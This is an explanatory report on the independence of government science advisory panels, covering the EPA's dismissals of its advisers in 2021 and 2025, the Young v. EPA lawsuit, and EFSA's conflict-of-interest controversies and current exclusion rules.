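GAO did not examine whether any of these members had a conflict, so the missing signatures don't show that the EPA appointed people it should have excluded. The problem also predated Pruitt, since the Office of Government Ethics had found similar weaknesses in forms from 2015. For one committee, no official had signed off on any of the forms.

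Understaffing was part of the cause. At times in 2017, the EPA's ethics office had fewer than three full-time positions, and the office had not done spot checks on the officials who reviewed advisers' forms. The EPA accepted GAO's recommendation to evaluate these reviews and said it had since resolved the staffing problem. But in 2017, when it banned grantees to protect its committees' independence, the agency could not show that it had fully checked all committee members for conflicts that federal law already prohibited.

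## The dismissal of the EPA's science advisers in 2021 and 2025

The courts struck down Pruitt's ban on grant holders because the EPA had not justified it, but an administrator can also change a panel by dismissing its members. In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed their successors, and neither administration had to show that any adviser had a conflict of interest.

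The seven-member clean air committee advises on national limits for six common pollutants, including soot, ozone and lead. If the EPA proposes a limit that differs in an important way from the committee's advice, the Clean Air Act requires the agency to explain why. S. Stanley Young, one of the advisers Regan dismissed, stressed this rule in his complaint in *Young v. EPA*. *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a Foley Hoag article by a lawyer who follows the committee, calls agreement with its advice "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for a limit to survive in court. An administrator who wants a limit the committee doesn't recommend therefore has a strong reason to replace its members.

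### Regan's dismissal of both panels

On March 31, 2021, a career EPA employee emailed all 49 members to tell them they had lost their seats, E&E News reported. Some had years left in their terms. The members could reapply, but Regan did not promise to take anyone back.

The EPA gave three reasons for the 2021 dismissals. Pruitt's directive had kept qualified academics off the panels. The agency had abolished the specialist groups that for decades had helped the clean air committee review individual pollutants. It had also bypassed its normal appointment process, as GAO reported in 2019.

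These problems were real, and others had documented them, but Regan did not have to dismiss everyone to fix them. He could have reviewed the 20 appointments whose process GAO had criticized and filled the other seats as terms ended. John Graham, who chaired the Science Advisory Board, thought it "obviously inappropriate" to cut terms short. He warned that Regan would seem to want advice only from scientists he had appointed.

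Graham's own board was good evidence for his side, because it had criticized several of the Trump administration's plans to loosen regulations. The clean air committee was weaker evidence. Its chair, Louis Anthony Cox, was a consultant who had worked for the American Petroleum Institute, and under him the committee had recommended leaving the soot limits unchanged, against the conclusions of the EPA's career staff.

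Regan named all seven members of the clean air committee in June 2021, choosing from 100 candidates. Four had served on it before, including two whom the previous administration had selected, according to the EPA. In August he named 47 people to the Science Advisory Board, six of them from the 2020 board. Neither panel included anyone employed by a manufacturer or an energy company.

### The lawsuit by Young and Cox

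Young, a statistician who had served on the Science Advisory Board, sued the EPA in October 2021, and Cox joined him three weeks later. According to a Climate Litigation Database summary, Young alleged that Regan had "abruptly fired" the advisers, packed the panels with academics who held large EPA grants, and included nobody from the regulated industries. They asked the court to halt the work of both panels and bar the EPA from using their advice until the agency had rebuilt the panels.

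Their claim relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires fair balance. In a brief supporting them, the Atlantic Legal Foundation argued that the EPA had deliberately excluded every scientist affiliated with industry from the clean air committee, and that the committee's work went beyond "technocratic tasks". This argument has some merit, since the committee also advises on strategies for meeting the limits, which company scientists may know well. But the Act requires a balance of viewpoints, not employers.

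In September 2022, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the EPA on the clean air committee (*Young v. U.S. EPA*, 2022). He found that the committee's job was technical and scientific, so the Clean Air Act did not require a member from industry (Climate Litigation Database, *Young v. EPA*). He also found that the EPA had adequate safeguards against improper influence and had not acted arbitrarily. He put the claims about the Science Advisory Board on hold.

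In July 2024 the appeals court in Washington threw out that ruling without deciding whether the committee was balanced. It held in *Young v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) that the two men lacked standing, because they had not shown that the selection process was biased against them and had conceded that they had no individual right to a seat. They had argued that the EPA passed over candidates who saw no case for stricter limits. Judge Justin Walker replied that the committee's view on "one isolated standard" did not show that the selection was biased, according to E&E News' *DC Circuit rebuffs claims from EPA advisers Biden fired*.

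Another appeals court was less reluctant in 2020, when it revived the Massachusetts challenge to Pruitt's ban. Judge William Kayatta wrote that fairness, balance and influence "are not foreign to courts", Courthouse News reported. Young and Cox had difficulty showing that the EPA had harmed them, because a candidate who loses an open competition for one of seven seats can rarely prove why. In the earlier Washington case, Robyn Wilson could show harm because the EPA conceded that she had lost her seat under a written rule.

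This gives officials a perverse incentive to avoid written rules. Because Pruitt wrote down a rule, the courts could examine its reasoning and find it inadequate. It is much harder to challenge an administrator who dismisses everyone and then chooses new members one by one.

### The dismissal in January 2025

On January 28, 2025, eight days after President Trump's second inauguration, acting administrator James Payne told both panels by email that the EPA was resetting them. Regan had also described his dismissals as a reset. Payne wrote that the agency needed advice "consistent with its legal obligations to advance our core mission", and a press officer added that the move would reverse the previous administration's "politicization" of the panels, according to Connecticut Public's *Why members of two of EPA's influential science advisory committees were let go* (2025). Neither Payne nor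 the press officer identified a flawed appointment or mistaken advice, so Regan's reasons were easier to check, whether or not they justified the dismissals.

The clean air committee had recently recommended tighter limits on fine particles, or soot, which the EPA adopted in 2024. The committee was starting work on ozone when Payne dismissed it. In 2025 the EPA asked a federal court to throw out the new soot limit, but the court upheld it in June 2026, Smart Cities Dive reported.

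The EPA took far longer to find replacements than it had in 2021. *Zeldin to choose new slate of air advisers* (Reilly, 2025) reports that the agency invited nominations in May 2025 and received 64 for the clean air committee. Administrator Lee Zeldin did not name the committee's members until March 9, 2026, and he named the Science Advisory Board on April 17. Both panels had been empty for more than a year. In 2021, Regan had filled the clean air committee in 11 weeks and the board in four months.

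### Who advises the EPA in late 2026

The table sorts the members by the employers in the EPA's announcements.

| Main employer | Clean air committee, June 2021 | Clean air committee, March 2026 | Science Advisory Board, August 2021 | Science Advisory Board, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 6 | 0 | 36 | 21 |
| Government, tribe or public utility | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
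| Environmental or farm group | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Manufacturer or energy company | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Consultancy, medical practice or other small firm | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 47 | 37 |

Cox chairs the clean air committee again, and Young is a member. Both had sued over an earlier committee because it had nobody from industry. The new committee has nobody from a university, although many academics were nominated, according to Reilly and Guillén (2026), in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*. One member works for the steelmaker Nucor and another for Orion Engineered Carbons, which makes carbon black, a powder used in tires. In the EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* (2026), Zeldin stressed that he had appointed two state officials. They should at least give the committee practical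 knowledge of enforcing the limits.

By law, one of the committee's seven members must be a physician. That seat went to Brian Joondeph, an eye doctor and political commentator. Joselow (2026) reported in *The New York Times* that for 50 years it had gone to lung specialists, heart specialists and others who had researched how dirty air causes disease. Joondeph meets the legal requirement, but the committee has lost that expertise.

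The Science Advisory Board changed less. Academics still hold 21 of its 37 seats, the same number reported in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026). Two of the five company scientists work for Chemours, and the others work for Corteva, Dow and ExxonMobil. Chemours makes PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals" that the EPA regulates in drinking water.

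The public knows little about the members' other ties. The EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Science Advisory Board* (2026) lists only names and employers, as does the announcement for the clean air committee. Members' financial disclosure forms are confidential, and the agency does not appear to have published any waivers or recusals for either panel. It may not have needed many waivers, because the class-matter exemption would probably let Nucor's employee advise on an air quality standard unless she owned a lot of Nucor stock.

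Both panels seem to be working again. The clean air committee scheduled its first public meeting for July 22, 2026, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. An EPA list updated on November 17 shows four more committee meetings by November 19 and seven Science Advisory Board meeting days from June 15 to December 7. The list contains only meeting notices, so it does not prove that every meeting took place.

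The clean air committee is likely to review the limits for lead, ozone and nitrogen oxides, and its seven members can't cover all the science. In Environmental Protection Network's *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members’ Comments for the Public Meeting* (2026), former members asked the EPA to bring back the specialist groups. They pointed out that the committee had tried working without such groups in 2019 and found that it lacked the expertise to judge whether a standard was adequate. Cox, then the committee's chair, reported this to the EPA.

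### The empty children's health committee

An administrator can also silence a panel without dismissing anyone. The Children's Health Protection Advisory Committee had advised the EPA for nearly three decades on subjects such as lead and pesticides. In August 2025 the agency called for candidates and planned to have new members in place by March 1, 2026. The existing members' terms ended that February, and the EPA appointed no successors.

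By September 30 the committee had no active members and had not met in over a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Former CHPAC members urge EPA to restore Children's Health Protection Advisory Committee* (2026). The EPA's November list still shows no meetings for it in 2026. Yet the committee formally exists. Its charter runs until August 2027, and the administration's strategy on childhood disease includes work for it.

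The delay may be due to neglect rather than hostility. *EPA's children's health advisory committee languishes* (Borst, 2026) reports that some members worried the agency was sidelining experts or planning to fill the seats with chemical industry scientists, but had no proof of either. The EPA could make appointments when it wanted to, and in July it named 21 new members to its committee on farms and rural communities.

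### What would restrain an official who can replace everyone

Conflict-of-interest rules apply to people an official has already decided to consider. They can exclude a scientist whose stock holdings create a conflict, but they don't stop the official from dismissing a whole panel whose members have no financial conflicts, or from choosing like-minded replacements, as the FDA's 2026 peptide panel also showed. Curbing these practices requires limits on the official's power to dismiss and appoint advisers.

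Staggered terms are the simplest limit, because only some of the seats open up each year. If equal numbers of terms end each year, then:

share of seats replaced = years in office ÷ length of a term in years

With staggered three-year terms, a new administrator replaces a third of the panel in the first year and has appointed a majority by the end of the second. To keep a four-year administration from appointing a majority, terms would have to last at least eight years. Terms that long would discourage busy scientists from serving and keep bad appointees on the panel for longer. Shorter staggered terms would still prevent the whole panel from changing at once. The terms on Zeldin's clean air committee are not staggered, since all seven members serve from 2026 to 2028.

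Staggering terms also fails if too many of them end together. In April 2026 the EPA's Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals had one vacancy and ten expiring terms on a panel of up to 20, so a single round of appointments could fill a majority of the seats. After the EPA chose the new members, the Environmental Defense Fund accused it of stacking the committee with industry representatives (*Trump EPA stacks science panel with chemical industry insiders*, 2026).

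Even well-staggered terms do little to protect a panel if an administrator can end them early, as Regan and Payne did. Under federal regulations, advisory committee members serve at the pleasure of the official who appoints them unless a statute, a presidential directive or the committee's founding authority provides otherwise. A fixed term alone does not prevent dismissal. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington held in *Severino v. Biden* that the President could dismiss a council member of the Administrative Conference, which studies agency procedure, before his three-year term ended, because the statute did not clearly restrict removal.

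Congress could explicitly limit dismissals to reasons such as misconduct, missed meetings or an undisclosed conflict of interest. The Supreme Court has become less willing to let Congress protect officials from dismissal, mainly those who exercise executive power. Scientists who only give advice have a better claim to protection, though a court might not agree. The EPA could adopt a similar rule itself, but a later administrator could repeal it.

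Having an outside body nominate members would limit the choice of replacements. US law allows this, because Congress already requires it for the EPA's pesticide panel. The Administrator must choose that panel's permanent members from nominees of the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. The President can replace the leaders of both federal agencies, so the National Academies would be more independent nominators.

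The EPA can also hand a whole review to the National Academies, as it did with its draft assessment of formaldehyde. The American Chemistry Council then sued both the EPA and the Academies, claiming that the Academies' committee violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act (*American Chemistry Council, Inc. v. National Academy of Sciences*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). Outside selection prevents an official with a preferred answer from choosing the panel, but people can still dispute who is on it, and the agency still decides whether to commission the review.

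A panel with no connection to the government is safer from dismissal but easier to ignore. *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits* (Borst, 2026) reports that two nonprofits began regrouping former members of the clean air and children's health committees in July 2026. Zeldin can't dismiss them, but the EPA doesn't have to explain why it rejects their advice.

None of these limits would fill an empty seat. To prevent vacancies, Congress could let members stay until their successors take over, which would have kept the children's health committee in existence after February. An administrator who wanted the old members to leave would then have to appoint new ones.

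## EFSA and an industry-funded science institute, 2010–2013

Disputes over the EPA's panels were mostly about officials choosing the advisers they wanted, but the dispute at EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, was about the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), an outside organization funded by food and chemical companies. EFSA's board chair left to run ILSI's European branch, and scientists who had promoted a method for judging chemicals wrote EFSA's assessment of that method. EFSA tightened its rules in 2011 and 2012, but in 2013 a campaign group still found conflicts of interest among more than half of EFSA's experts.

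### A forum or a lobby group

The International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) is a non-profit organization in which scientists from companies, universities and governments work on shared problems, such as how to tell whether a chemical in food is safe. Multinational food, chemical, pesticide, biotechnology and drug companies fund it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, lists Coca-Cola, Heinz, Kraft, General Foods and Procter & Gamble among ILSI's founders in its report *Unhappy meal. The European Food Safety Authority's independence problem* (2013). The group had first named the tobacco company Philip Morris as a co-founder, but corrected the mistake a week later.

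ILSI describes its aim as "a balanced approach to solving problems of common concern". Its defenders can point out that companies hold much of the data on their own chemicals and employ many of the toxicologists, so a forum without them would have less data and expertise. Academics and government scientists take part too, and the results often appear in journals where anyone can criticize them.

Critics call ILSI a lobby group. It can help its funders without arguing for any particular product, because a change in how regulators test chemicals can affect thousands of products at once. The companies also influence which problems the scientists work on. Corporate Europe Observatory thought that industry influenced EFSA's experts mainly gradually, through long working relationships and shared assumptions, and that the agency was wrong to look for corrupt individuals. ILSI could be both a lobby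 group and a scientific institute, since a method can be good science and also save its sponsors a lot of money.

### The chair of EFSA's board

Diána Bánáti ran a food research institute in Budapest when she joined EFSA's Management Board in 2006, and became its chair in 2008. In September 2010 José Bové, a French Green member of the European Parliament, demanded her resignation because she also sat on ILSI's board. She had not declared the position, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *EFSA Management Board Chair Resigns Over ILSI Conflict of Interest* (2012). Bánáti stayed at EFSA and said she would give up the ILSI seat.

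In May 2012 she accepted a job as head of ILSI Europe. EFSA asked her to resign from its board, and she did so on May 8. EFSA (2012) announced that the new job was "not compatible" with her role there. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *EFSA Chair Moves to Food Industry Lobby Group* (2012), the campaigner Nina Holland called it totally unacceptable that someone could go straight from one position to the other.

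Bánáti's board set EFSA's policy on independence and appointed the scientists who wrote its scientific opinions, though she had no say in the opinions themselves. She was still the board's chair when EFSA adopted a new independence policy in December 2011.

EFSA had little power over Bánáti's next job. EU staff must report any new job they take within two years of leaving, and their agency can forbid some of these jobs. This rule did not cover board members or outside experts because they are not staff, as the European Court of Auditors pointed out in *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012). Only the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, could dismiss a board member. A cooling-off period for new members would not have helped, since Bánáti was leaving the agency for industry.

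### The food-additives panel

Some of the scientists on EFSA's panels also worked with ILSI. In June 2011, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Exposed* reported that 11 of the 20 members of the food-additives panel had a conflict of interest. Four members, including the chair, John Christian Larsen, had not declared that they were working with ILSI Europe.

The figure of 11 depends on a broad definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which includes interests that have only the potential to conflict with a person's duties. The campaigners thought that only four of the 20 would have lost their seats under the newer rules of the European Medicines Agency, which does similar work on drugs.

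The complaint about undeclared work is harder to reject as a dispute over definitions. EFSA required its experts to declare even unpaid advice on subjects within its remit, and it treated an omission as an apparent breach of trust that could lead to dismissal.

### How the threshold of toxicological concern works

The most revealing dispute was about a method. Laboratories can now detect traces of many chemicals in food that nobody has tested for toxicity, such as impurities or substances that form when a pesticide breaks down. Testing them all would take years and use a great many animals. The threshold of toxicological concern (TTC) is a shortcut. It estimates how much of an untested chemical people can safely swallow every day from the toxicity of tested chemicals with similar structures. An agency applies it in four steps:

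1. Identify the chemical's structure, and stop if it belongs to a group the method can't handle, such as metals, proteins or chemicals that build up in the body.
2. Use the structure to place the chemical in one of the groups below.
3. Estimate how much of it people swallow, taking care not to guess too low.
4. Compare the intake with the group's threshold. If the intake is lower, harm is very unlikely and the agency needs no more data. If it is higher, the agency needs a fuller assessment.

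The thresholds come from EFSA's *Draft Scientific Opinion on Exploring options for providing preliminary advice* (2011). They are in micrograms (millionths of a gram).

| Group | Threshold for a 60 kg adult, per day | Threshold per kg of body weight, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Structure suggests that the chemical could damage DNA | 0.15 | 0.0025 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates, which can harm the nervous system | 18 | 0.3 |
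| Other chemicals of moderate or high expected toxicity | 90 | 1.5 |
| Other chemicals of low expected toxicity | 1,800 | 30 |

An adult who swallows 30 micrograms a day of a chemical in the third group takes in a third of the threshold, so nobody would have to test the chemical. For a child who weighs 10 kg, the threshold is 15 micrograms, and the same intake is twice that. If the chemical's structure suggested that it could damage DNA, the adult's intake would be 200 times the threshold. The method therefore depends heavily on putting each chemical in the right group.

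The two higher thresholds date from 1996, when Munro and three colleagues collected animal studies of 613 chemicals. They sorted the chemicals into three classes by structure. For each chemical they took the highest dose that had no observed effect, and for each class they found the dose that 95 percent of its chemicals equaled or exceeded. They then calculated:

threshold = that dose × 60 kg ÷ 100

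In the most toxic class the dose was 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 9 milligrams for a 60-kilogram person. Dividing by 100 gives 0.09 milligrams, or 90 micrograms. The division allows for people being more sensitive than laboratory animals, and for some people being more sensitive than others.

About 5 percent of the tested chemicals in each class were more toxic than this calculation assumes, so they have a safety margin of less than 100. Whether that is acceptable is partly a value judgment. The method also assumes that untested chemicals resemble the tested ones. A contractor hired by EFSA to check this assumption found that the databases behind the thresholds were broadly representative of chemicals in general.

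The two lower thresholds come from a 2004 paper by Kroes and colleagues, who wrote it as an expert group of ILSI's European branch.

### How promoters of the method came to judge it

EFSA set up a working group on the TTC in 2008, which worked from January 2009 to May 2011 (Callaghan, 2014, *EFSA guilty of 'maladministration'*). In December 2011 the Pesticide Action Network Europe (PAN Europe), a campaign group, published a report on the members' backgrounds. It complained that ten of the 13 had previously promoted the TTC, according to Food Packaging Forum's summary, *TTC*. Two members, Aldert Piersma and Josef Schlatter, had co-written the 2004 paper.

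This overlap could have arisen without anyone planning it, because few toxicologists specialize in a method like the TTC, and ILSI had already gathered many of them in its own expert groups. When EFsA wanted people who understood the TTC, the ones with relevant publications were often those who had helped to develop or promote it. Recruiting colleagues one already knows makes the overlap larger. PAN Europe obtained EFSA documents that it said showed this kind of recruitment. It reported in *EFSA had no control over infiltration of toxics working group* that Susan Barlow, a consultant with long-standing ties to ILSI, had organized the group, and that EFSA's management had not evaluated the choice of members as its own rules required.

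EFSA argued that no single expert can dominate a group decision. That is a good answer when one panel member is biased, but not when ten of 13 start with the same position. EFSA's other safeguard was review by the Scientific Committee, a senior body that coordinates the panels. But four of the committee's 16 members, Barlow, Larsen, Schlatter and David Lovell, had also served on the working group and were therefore reviewing their own work.

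The auditors described what seems to be the same case without naming the method. They found that most members of one EFSA body had been "advocates" of the concept they were analyzing. In another case, two experts were advising a private organization on a concept while they reviewed it for EFSA. The agency had decided that neither case involved a conflict of interest. EFSA replied to the auditors that its experts had not originated these concepts, which were usually in international use well before the agency existed. If this was meant to cover the TTC, it is only partly right, because the EU founded EFSA in 2002 and two of the four thresholds came from the 2004 paper.

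The EPA had deleted Deborah Rice's comments over her public stance on a chemical, whereas EFSA saw no problem with a group most of whose members had already endorsed the method under review. Authors also have more at stake than commentators, since rejecting the method would damage their own work.

The group may still have got the science right. Its draft was stricter than the 1996 paper on one point. It recommended cutting the separate threshold for chemicals of moderate toxicity from 540 micrograms to 90, because Munro and colleagues had based the higher figure on very few substances. The group kept the other thresholds after checking them against additional data. In its final opinion of July 2012, EFSA limited the method to substances such as impurities, contaminants and breakdown products. Companies could not use it to avoid the tests that EU law requires for pesticides and food additives.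 PAN Europe therefore exaggerated when it wrote that the group's aim was to let companies sell toxic chemicals without any toxicity tests.

Experts at a workshop that EFSA held with the World Health Organization in December 2014 also judged the TTC fit for purpose as a screening tool, according to the workshop's 2016 report. This is somewhat reassuring, although PAN Europe later complained that many of the same experts had worked on EFSA's 2019 guidance on the method. A review by toxicologists and statisticians who had never worked on the TTC would be more convincing. The developers could have explained the method to them as witnesses, the role the National Academies had suggested for experts with strong public positions.

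PAN Europe took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. In March 2014 the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found maladministration because EFSA had not responded adequately to the allegations and so had not dispelled the impression of a potential conflict. She also criticized two meetings EFSA had organized with ILSI, where the only campaigners present came from one animal rights group. EFSA (2014) stressed that she did not dispute that it had followed its own procedures. The ruling was narrower than some accounts suggest and did not decide whether the working group was biased.

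### The auditors, the Parliament and the new rules

The European Parliament asked the European Court of Auditors in 2011 to examine how EU agencies handled conflicts of interest. The auditors chose the four agencies that regulate food, medicines, chemicals and aviation, and concluded in 2012 that none managed conflicts adequately. EFSA and the medicines agency had the most advanced procedures, while the aviation agency had no policy of its own.

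EFSA's main problem was unclear criteria. Two board members had given up their ILSI positions after media criticism, but six scientific experts with ties to ILSI had kept theirs. EFSA required experts to declare the interests of close relatives but did not specify which were acceptable. Some experts' declarations contradicted their earlier ones, and staff did not always ask why.

EFSA replied that it had screened more than 8,000 declarations in 2011 and had excluded experts from all or part of its activities 356 times, or roughly once for every 22 declarations. The screening therefore had some effect, but the auditors' criticism was that staff had no consistent way to decide which interests mattered, and a large number of exclusions doesn't show that they had one.

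EFSA had new rules by the time the audit came out, and it said many of the audit's recommendations were "already integrated" into its work (EUbusiness' *Food safety watchdog among four slammed by EU court*). The auditors had finished their fieldwork in October 2011 and did not assess the changes.

The Parliament votes each year on whether to approve an agency's accounts. On May 10, 2012, two days after Bánáti resigned and before it had seen the audit, it postponed approval of EFSA's accounts for 2010. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Conflicts of interest scandals at EFSA* (2017) attributes the six-month delay to the Bánáti scandal. Her move probably contributed, but the Parliament also postponed approval for the medicines agency, which had no connection to her, and it had been concerned about conflicts of interest at EU agencies for at least a year.

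EFSA had adopted its new policy in December 2011 and published the detailed rules the following February. The main changes were:

- People employed by industry could no longer serve as experts.
- Two tables listed which interests were compatible with each role and which were not, so that staff would treat similar cases alike.
- Staff judged an interest by whether it fell within the subject of the expert's own panel.

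Experts could still take part in ILSI's activities, except in groups that advised on regulated products or developed methods for assessing them, according to an EFSA statement quoted in GMWatch's *Independence of EFSA's GMO risk assessment challenged*. This exception addressed the kind of overlap seen in the TTC group. But the rules had no cooling-off period for such work, so a scientist could leave an ILSI group and join an EFSA panel soon afterward.

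### The 2013 count

EFSA appointed new members to eight of its ten panels in 2012 and barred 85 experts under the new rules. To see what difference this had made, Corporate Europe Observatory and the journalist Stéphane Horel downloaded the declarations of all 209 experts on the panels and the Scientific Committee in April 2013. They classed 460 of the 849 declared interests, or 54 percent, as conflicts. These belonged to 122 of the experts, or 58 percent.

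People with conflicts were a majority on every panel except plant health, and all but two of the panel chairs had conflicts. On the nutrition panel, 17 of the 20 members had 113 conflicts between them, and one member of the animal-feed panel had 24. Most of the conflicts came from research funding and private consultancy, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *More than half of experts at the EU food safety authority*.

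These numbers depend mainly on which commercial ties are counted. The campaigners counted any tie within EFSA's whole remit, from pesticides to nutrition, while EFSA considered only ties related to the subject of the expert's own panel. EFSA (2013) gave the example of a member of the animal welfare panel who does industry-funded research on human nutrition. It saw no reason why that should impair the member's judgment of animal welfare, but the campaigners would have counted the funding as a conflict.

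EFSA's example is persuasive when the company has no business before the panel, but less so when the company sells several kinds of product. A scientist whose laboratory depends on a chemical company for nutrition research may not want to upset that company by criticizing its pesticides. A rule based on the panel's subject would allow this conflict, while a rule based on the agency's whole remit would exclude many people whose ties are harmless. It would be more accurate to ask whether the expert's funder has a stake in the panel's work, though staff would need to know a good deal about each company.

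The same choice weakens the campaigners' claim that the new rules had made no visible difference. They found about the same proportion of conflicted experts on the eight renewed panels as on the two older ones. But EFSA's rules targeted ties related to a panel's own subject, and the campaigners counted all ties together. The rules could have removed many of the ties they targeted without changing the total much.

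The campaigners also concluded that seven panel chairs and three vice-chairs should not have been appointed even under EFSA's own rules. EFSA insisted that it had applied the rules correctly. If the campaigners were right about even a few of the ten, EFSA had a problem with enforcing its policy as well as with the policy's scope.

The count probably missed some ties, because the campaigners included only those the experts had declared and left out undeclared ones they came across. EFSA relied on the same declarations and, the campaigners said, did not do even basic internet searches to check them. In 2014 a panel member left after a specialist website found €50,000 in undeclared income from a food company, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's chronology.

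Outsiders could make the count only because EFSA publishes its experts' declarations, as its board chair noted in *Commentary by Sue Davies, Chair of EFSA's management board* (2013). They could not do the same with the FDA's confidential forms. An agency that discloses more will tend to look worse by comparison, even if its experts have fewer ties.

Davies also argued that EFSA could not control some of the causes, such as public policies that encourage universities to work with companies. The campaigners partly agreed. EFSA's experts received only their expenses, had heavy workloads and spent much of their time reviewing companies' studies, some of which were partly secret. Such work does little for a young scientist's career, so a stricter rule on industry ties would probably have left EFSA short of experts unless the agency also made the job more attractive.

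The campaigners' figure had fallen to 46 percent by 2017. EFSA has since replaced the rules, most recently with its *Decision of the Executive Director on Competing Interest Management* (2025).

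## EFSA's current exclusion rules and the 2024 panel on genetically modified organisms

EFSA now bars anyone who currently works for or owns shares in the food industry from its scientific panels, whatever the panel's subject. But panel members may get up to a quarter of their relevant research funding from companies. In 2024 the campaign group Testbiotech found that almost half the members of EFSA's new panel on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) help to develop genetically engineered plants. EFSA saw no conflict of interest, because its rules don't treat most work of this kind as one.

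### From the 2017 policy to the 2025 rules

EFSA's Management Board adopted a new independence policy on June 21, 2017. The European Parliament had repeatedly asked for a two-year cooling-off period that covered every company whose products EFSA assesses. The board agreed to two years, but only for ties related to the subject of the expert's own panel. The final version included research funding in the cooling-off period, which an earlier draft had not, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *New EFSA independence policy likely rejects most Parliament demands* (2017). EFSA argued that it had to balance attracting experts against protecting itself from undue influence, in a statement reposted in WiredGov's *EFSA reinforces independence policy*.

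In 2023 EFSA hired consultants to evaluate the policy. Economisti Associati's *Ex post evaluation of the Policy on Independence* (2023), which drew on 37 interviews and 256 survey responses, found that the system was robust and that EFSA's reputation had improved. But it also found that the cooling-off periods had shrunk the pool of experts, especially in fields where companies pay for most of the innovation. Many of the people consulted were EFSA's own staff and experts, who tended to oppose stricter rules, while representatives of outside interest groups were more open to them.

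The board then adopted a revised policy in June 2024 (Venier, 2025). The policy, dated June 20, was to take effect only once the agency had detailed rules for applying it (EFSA, 2024). EFSA's executive director adopted those rules on March 27, 2025, and they have applied since the next day. In November 2025 the agency corrected some clerical errors. Minutes of a GMO panel meeting in mid-2026 still cite both the policy and the rules (EFSA, 2026).

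Most of the changes applied to people outside the panels. For example, scientists at national institutes who do the work of an EFSA working group under a grant must now meet the same standards as the group's members. For panel members, the ban on industry jobs and shares, the two-year cooling-off period and the 25 percent limit on research funding all date from the 2017 policy or earlier.

### What happens to an expert with each kind of tie

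The 2025 rules from EFSA include a table that staff use to screen experts. This is a simplified version:

| Tie | While it lasts | After it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Job in the food or feed industry, or with a lobby group | Cannot join any panel | Cannot join for two years or chair for five |
| Shares in a food or feed company | Cannot join any panel | Can join at once |
| Consultancy, management role or advisory seat related to the panel's subject | Cannot join the panel | Cannot join for two years |
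| The same roles on another subject | Can join, but must miss any agenda item that overlaps with the role | No restriction |
| Research on the panel's subject, more than 25% privately funded | Cannot join the panel | Cannot join for two years |
| Research on the panel's subject, 25% or less privately funded | No restriction | No restriction |
| Patent that is the main subject of the panel's work | Cannot join the panel | Cannot join for at least five years |
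| Patent related to part of the panel's work | Can join but not chair, and must miss related agenda items | No restriction |

The rules are slightly inconsistent about former industry employees. The main text applies the two-year period only to jobs related to the panel's subject, while the screening table applies it to any job in the food or feed industry.

EFSA also looks at how much of an expert's income comes from each organization. A management role or advisory seat counts as consultancy if it provides more than 5 percent of the expert's annual earnings. Any of these roles, including consultancy, counts as employment if it provides more than 25 percent. A nutrition consultant who earns a third of her income from one food company therefore counts as employed by it and can't join even the animal welfare panel. Industry funding for nutrition research would not keep her off that panel.

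The limits on ties to lobby groups apply to campaigners as well as to industry, so an employee of an environmental group that lobbies on pesticides can't join a panel. Teaching and research for a university or other public institution don't count as a conflict unless the person also helps decide how to regulate the products in question.

EFSA also counts the ties of close relatives, but only those of a spouse or registered partner and of children, grandchildren, parents or grandparents who depend on the expert financially. A relative's industry job or shares matter only if they overlap with the panel's subject. The rules don't cover an unregistered partner or a financially independent adult child, although either might influence an expert more than a small shareholding would.

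Experts also can't review their own work. If a paper they wrote is only part of the evidence, they can join the panel but must leave while the panel discusses it. If their work is the main subject, they can't join. This rule would have restricted the two scientists who helped assess the threshold of toxicological concern after co-writing a paper underlying it, but not colleagues who had only promoted the method.

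Unlike the FDA, EFSA can't grant waivers to members of its main panels. It can grant them for working groups, which draft opinions for the panels, and for meetings at which experts review pesticide assessments, but never to someone with a current industry job or shares. Before EFSA grants a waiver, staff must look for another expert and consider whether the person could contribute as a "hearing expert" instead. Hearing experts present information and answer questions, but they don't draft, deliberate or vote. EFSA publishes their declarations of interest without screening them.

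### A professor with money from a seed company

Suppose a professor of plant genetics applies to join the GMO panel. Over the past two years her laboratory has had €1 million for research. It spent €400,000 of this on genetically modified plants, including €90,000 from a seed company, and €600,000 on other subjects. The rest of the money was public. EFSA's calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the research money that the professor and her close relatives managed or benefited from over the two years. This comes to €1 million.
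2. Keep only the money for research on the panel's subject, which is €400,000.
3. Divide the private part of that money by the total: €90,000 ÷ €400,000 = 22.5 percent.

This is below 25 percent, so she can join the panel and even chair it. The next table changes one fact at a time.

| Change to the example | Can she join? |
|---|---|
| The company paid €120,000 of the €400,000, or 30% | No, until two years after the funding ends |
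| It paid €120,000, but she also had another €100,000 in public money for the same research, which makes the share 24% | Yes |
| It also paid for all €600,000 of her other research | Yes |
| Its €120,000 was a contribution to an EU-funded project | Yes, because such contributions don't count as private funding |
| She advises it on modified crops for €2,000 a year | No, until two years after she stops |
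| She owns €500 of its shares | No, until she sells them |
| Her husband develops modified crops for it | No, until two years after he leaves |

A €2,000 consulting fee keeps the scientist off the panel, but €90,000 for her laboratory does not. One reason is that she can spend the fee on herself. But if she lost the research money, her colleagues could lose their jobs and her work could be delayed for years, so the laboratory funding might give her a stronger reason not to offend the company.

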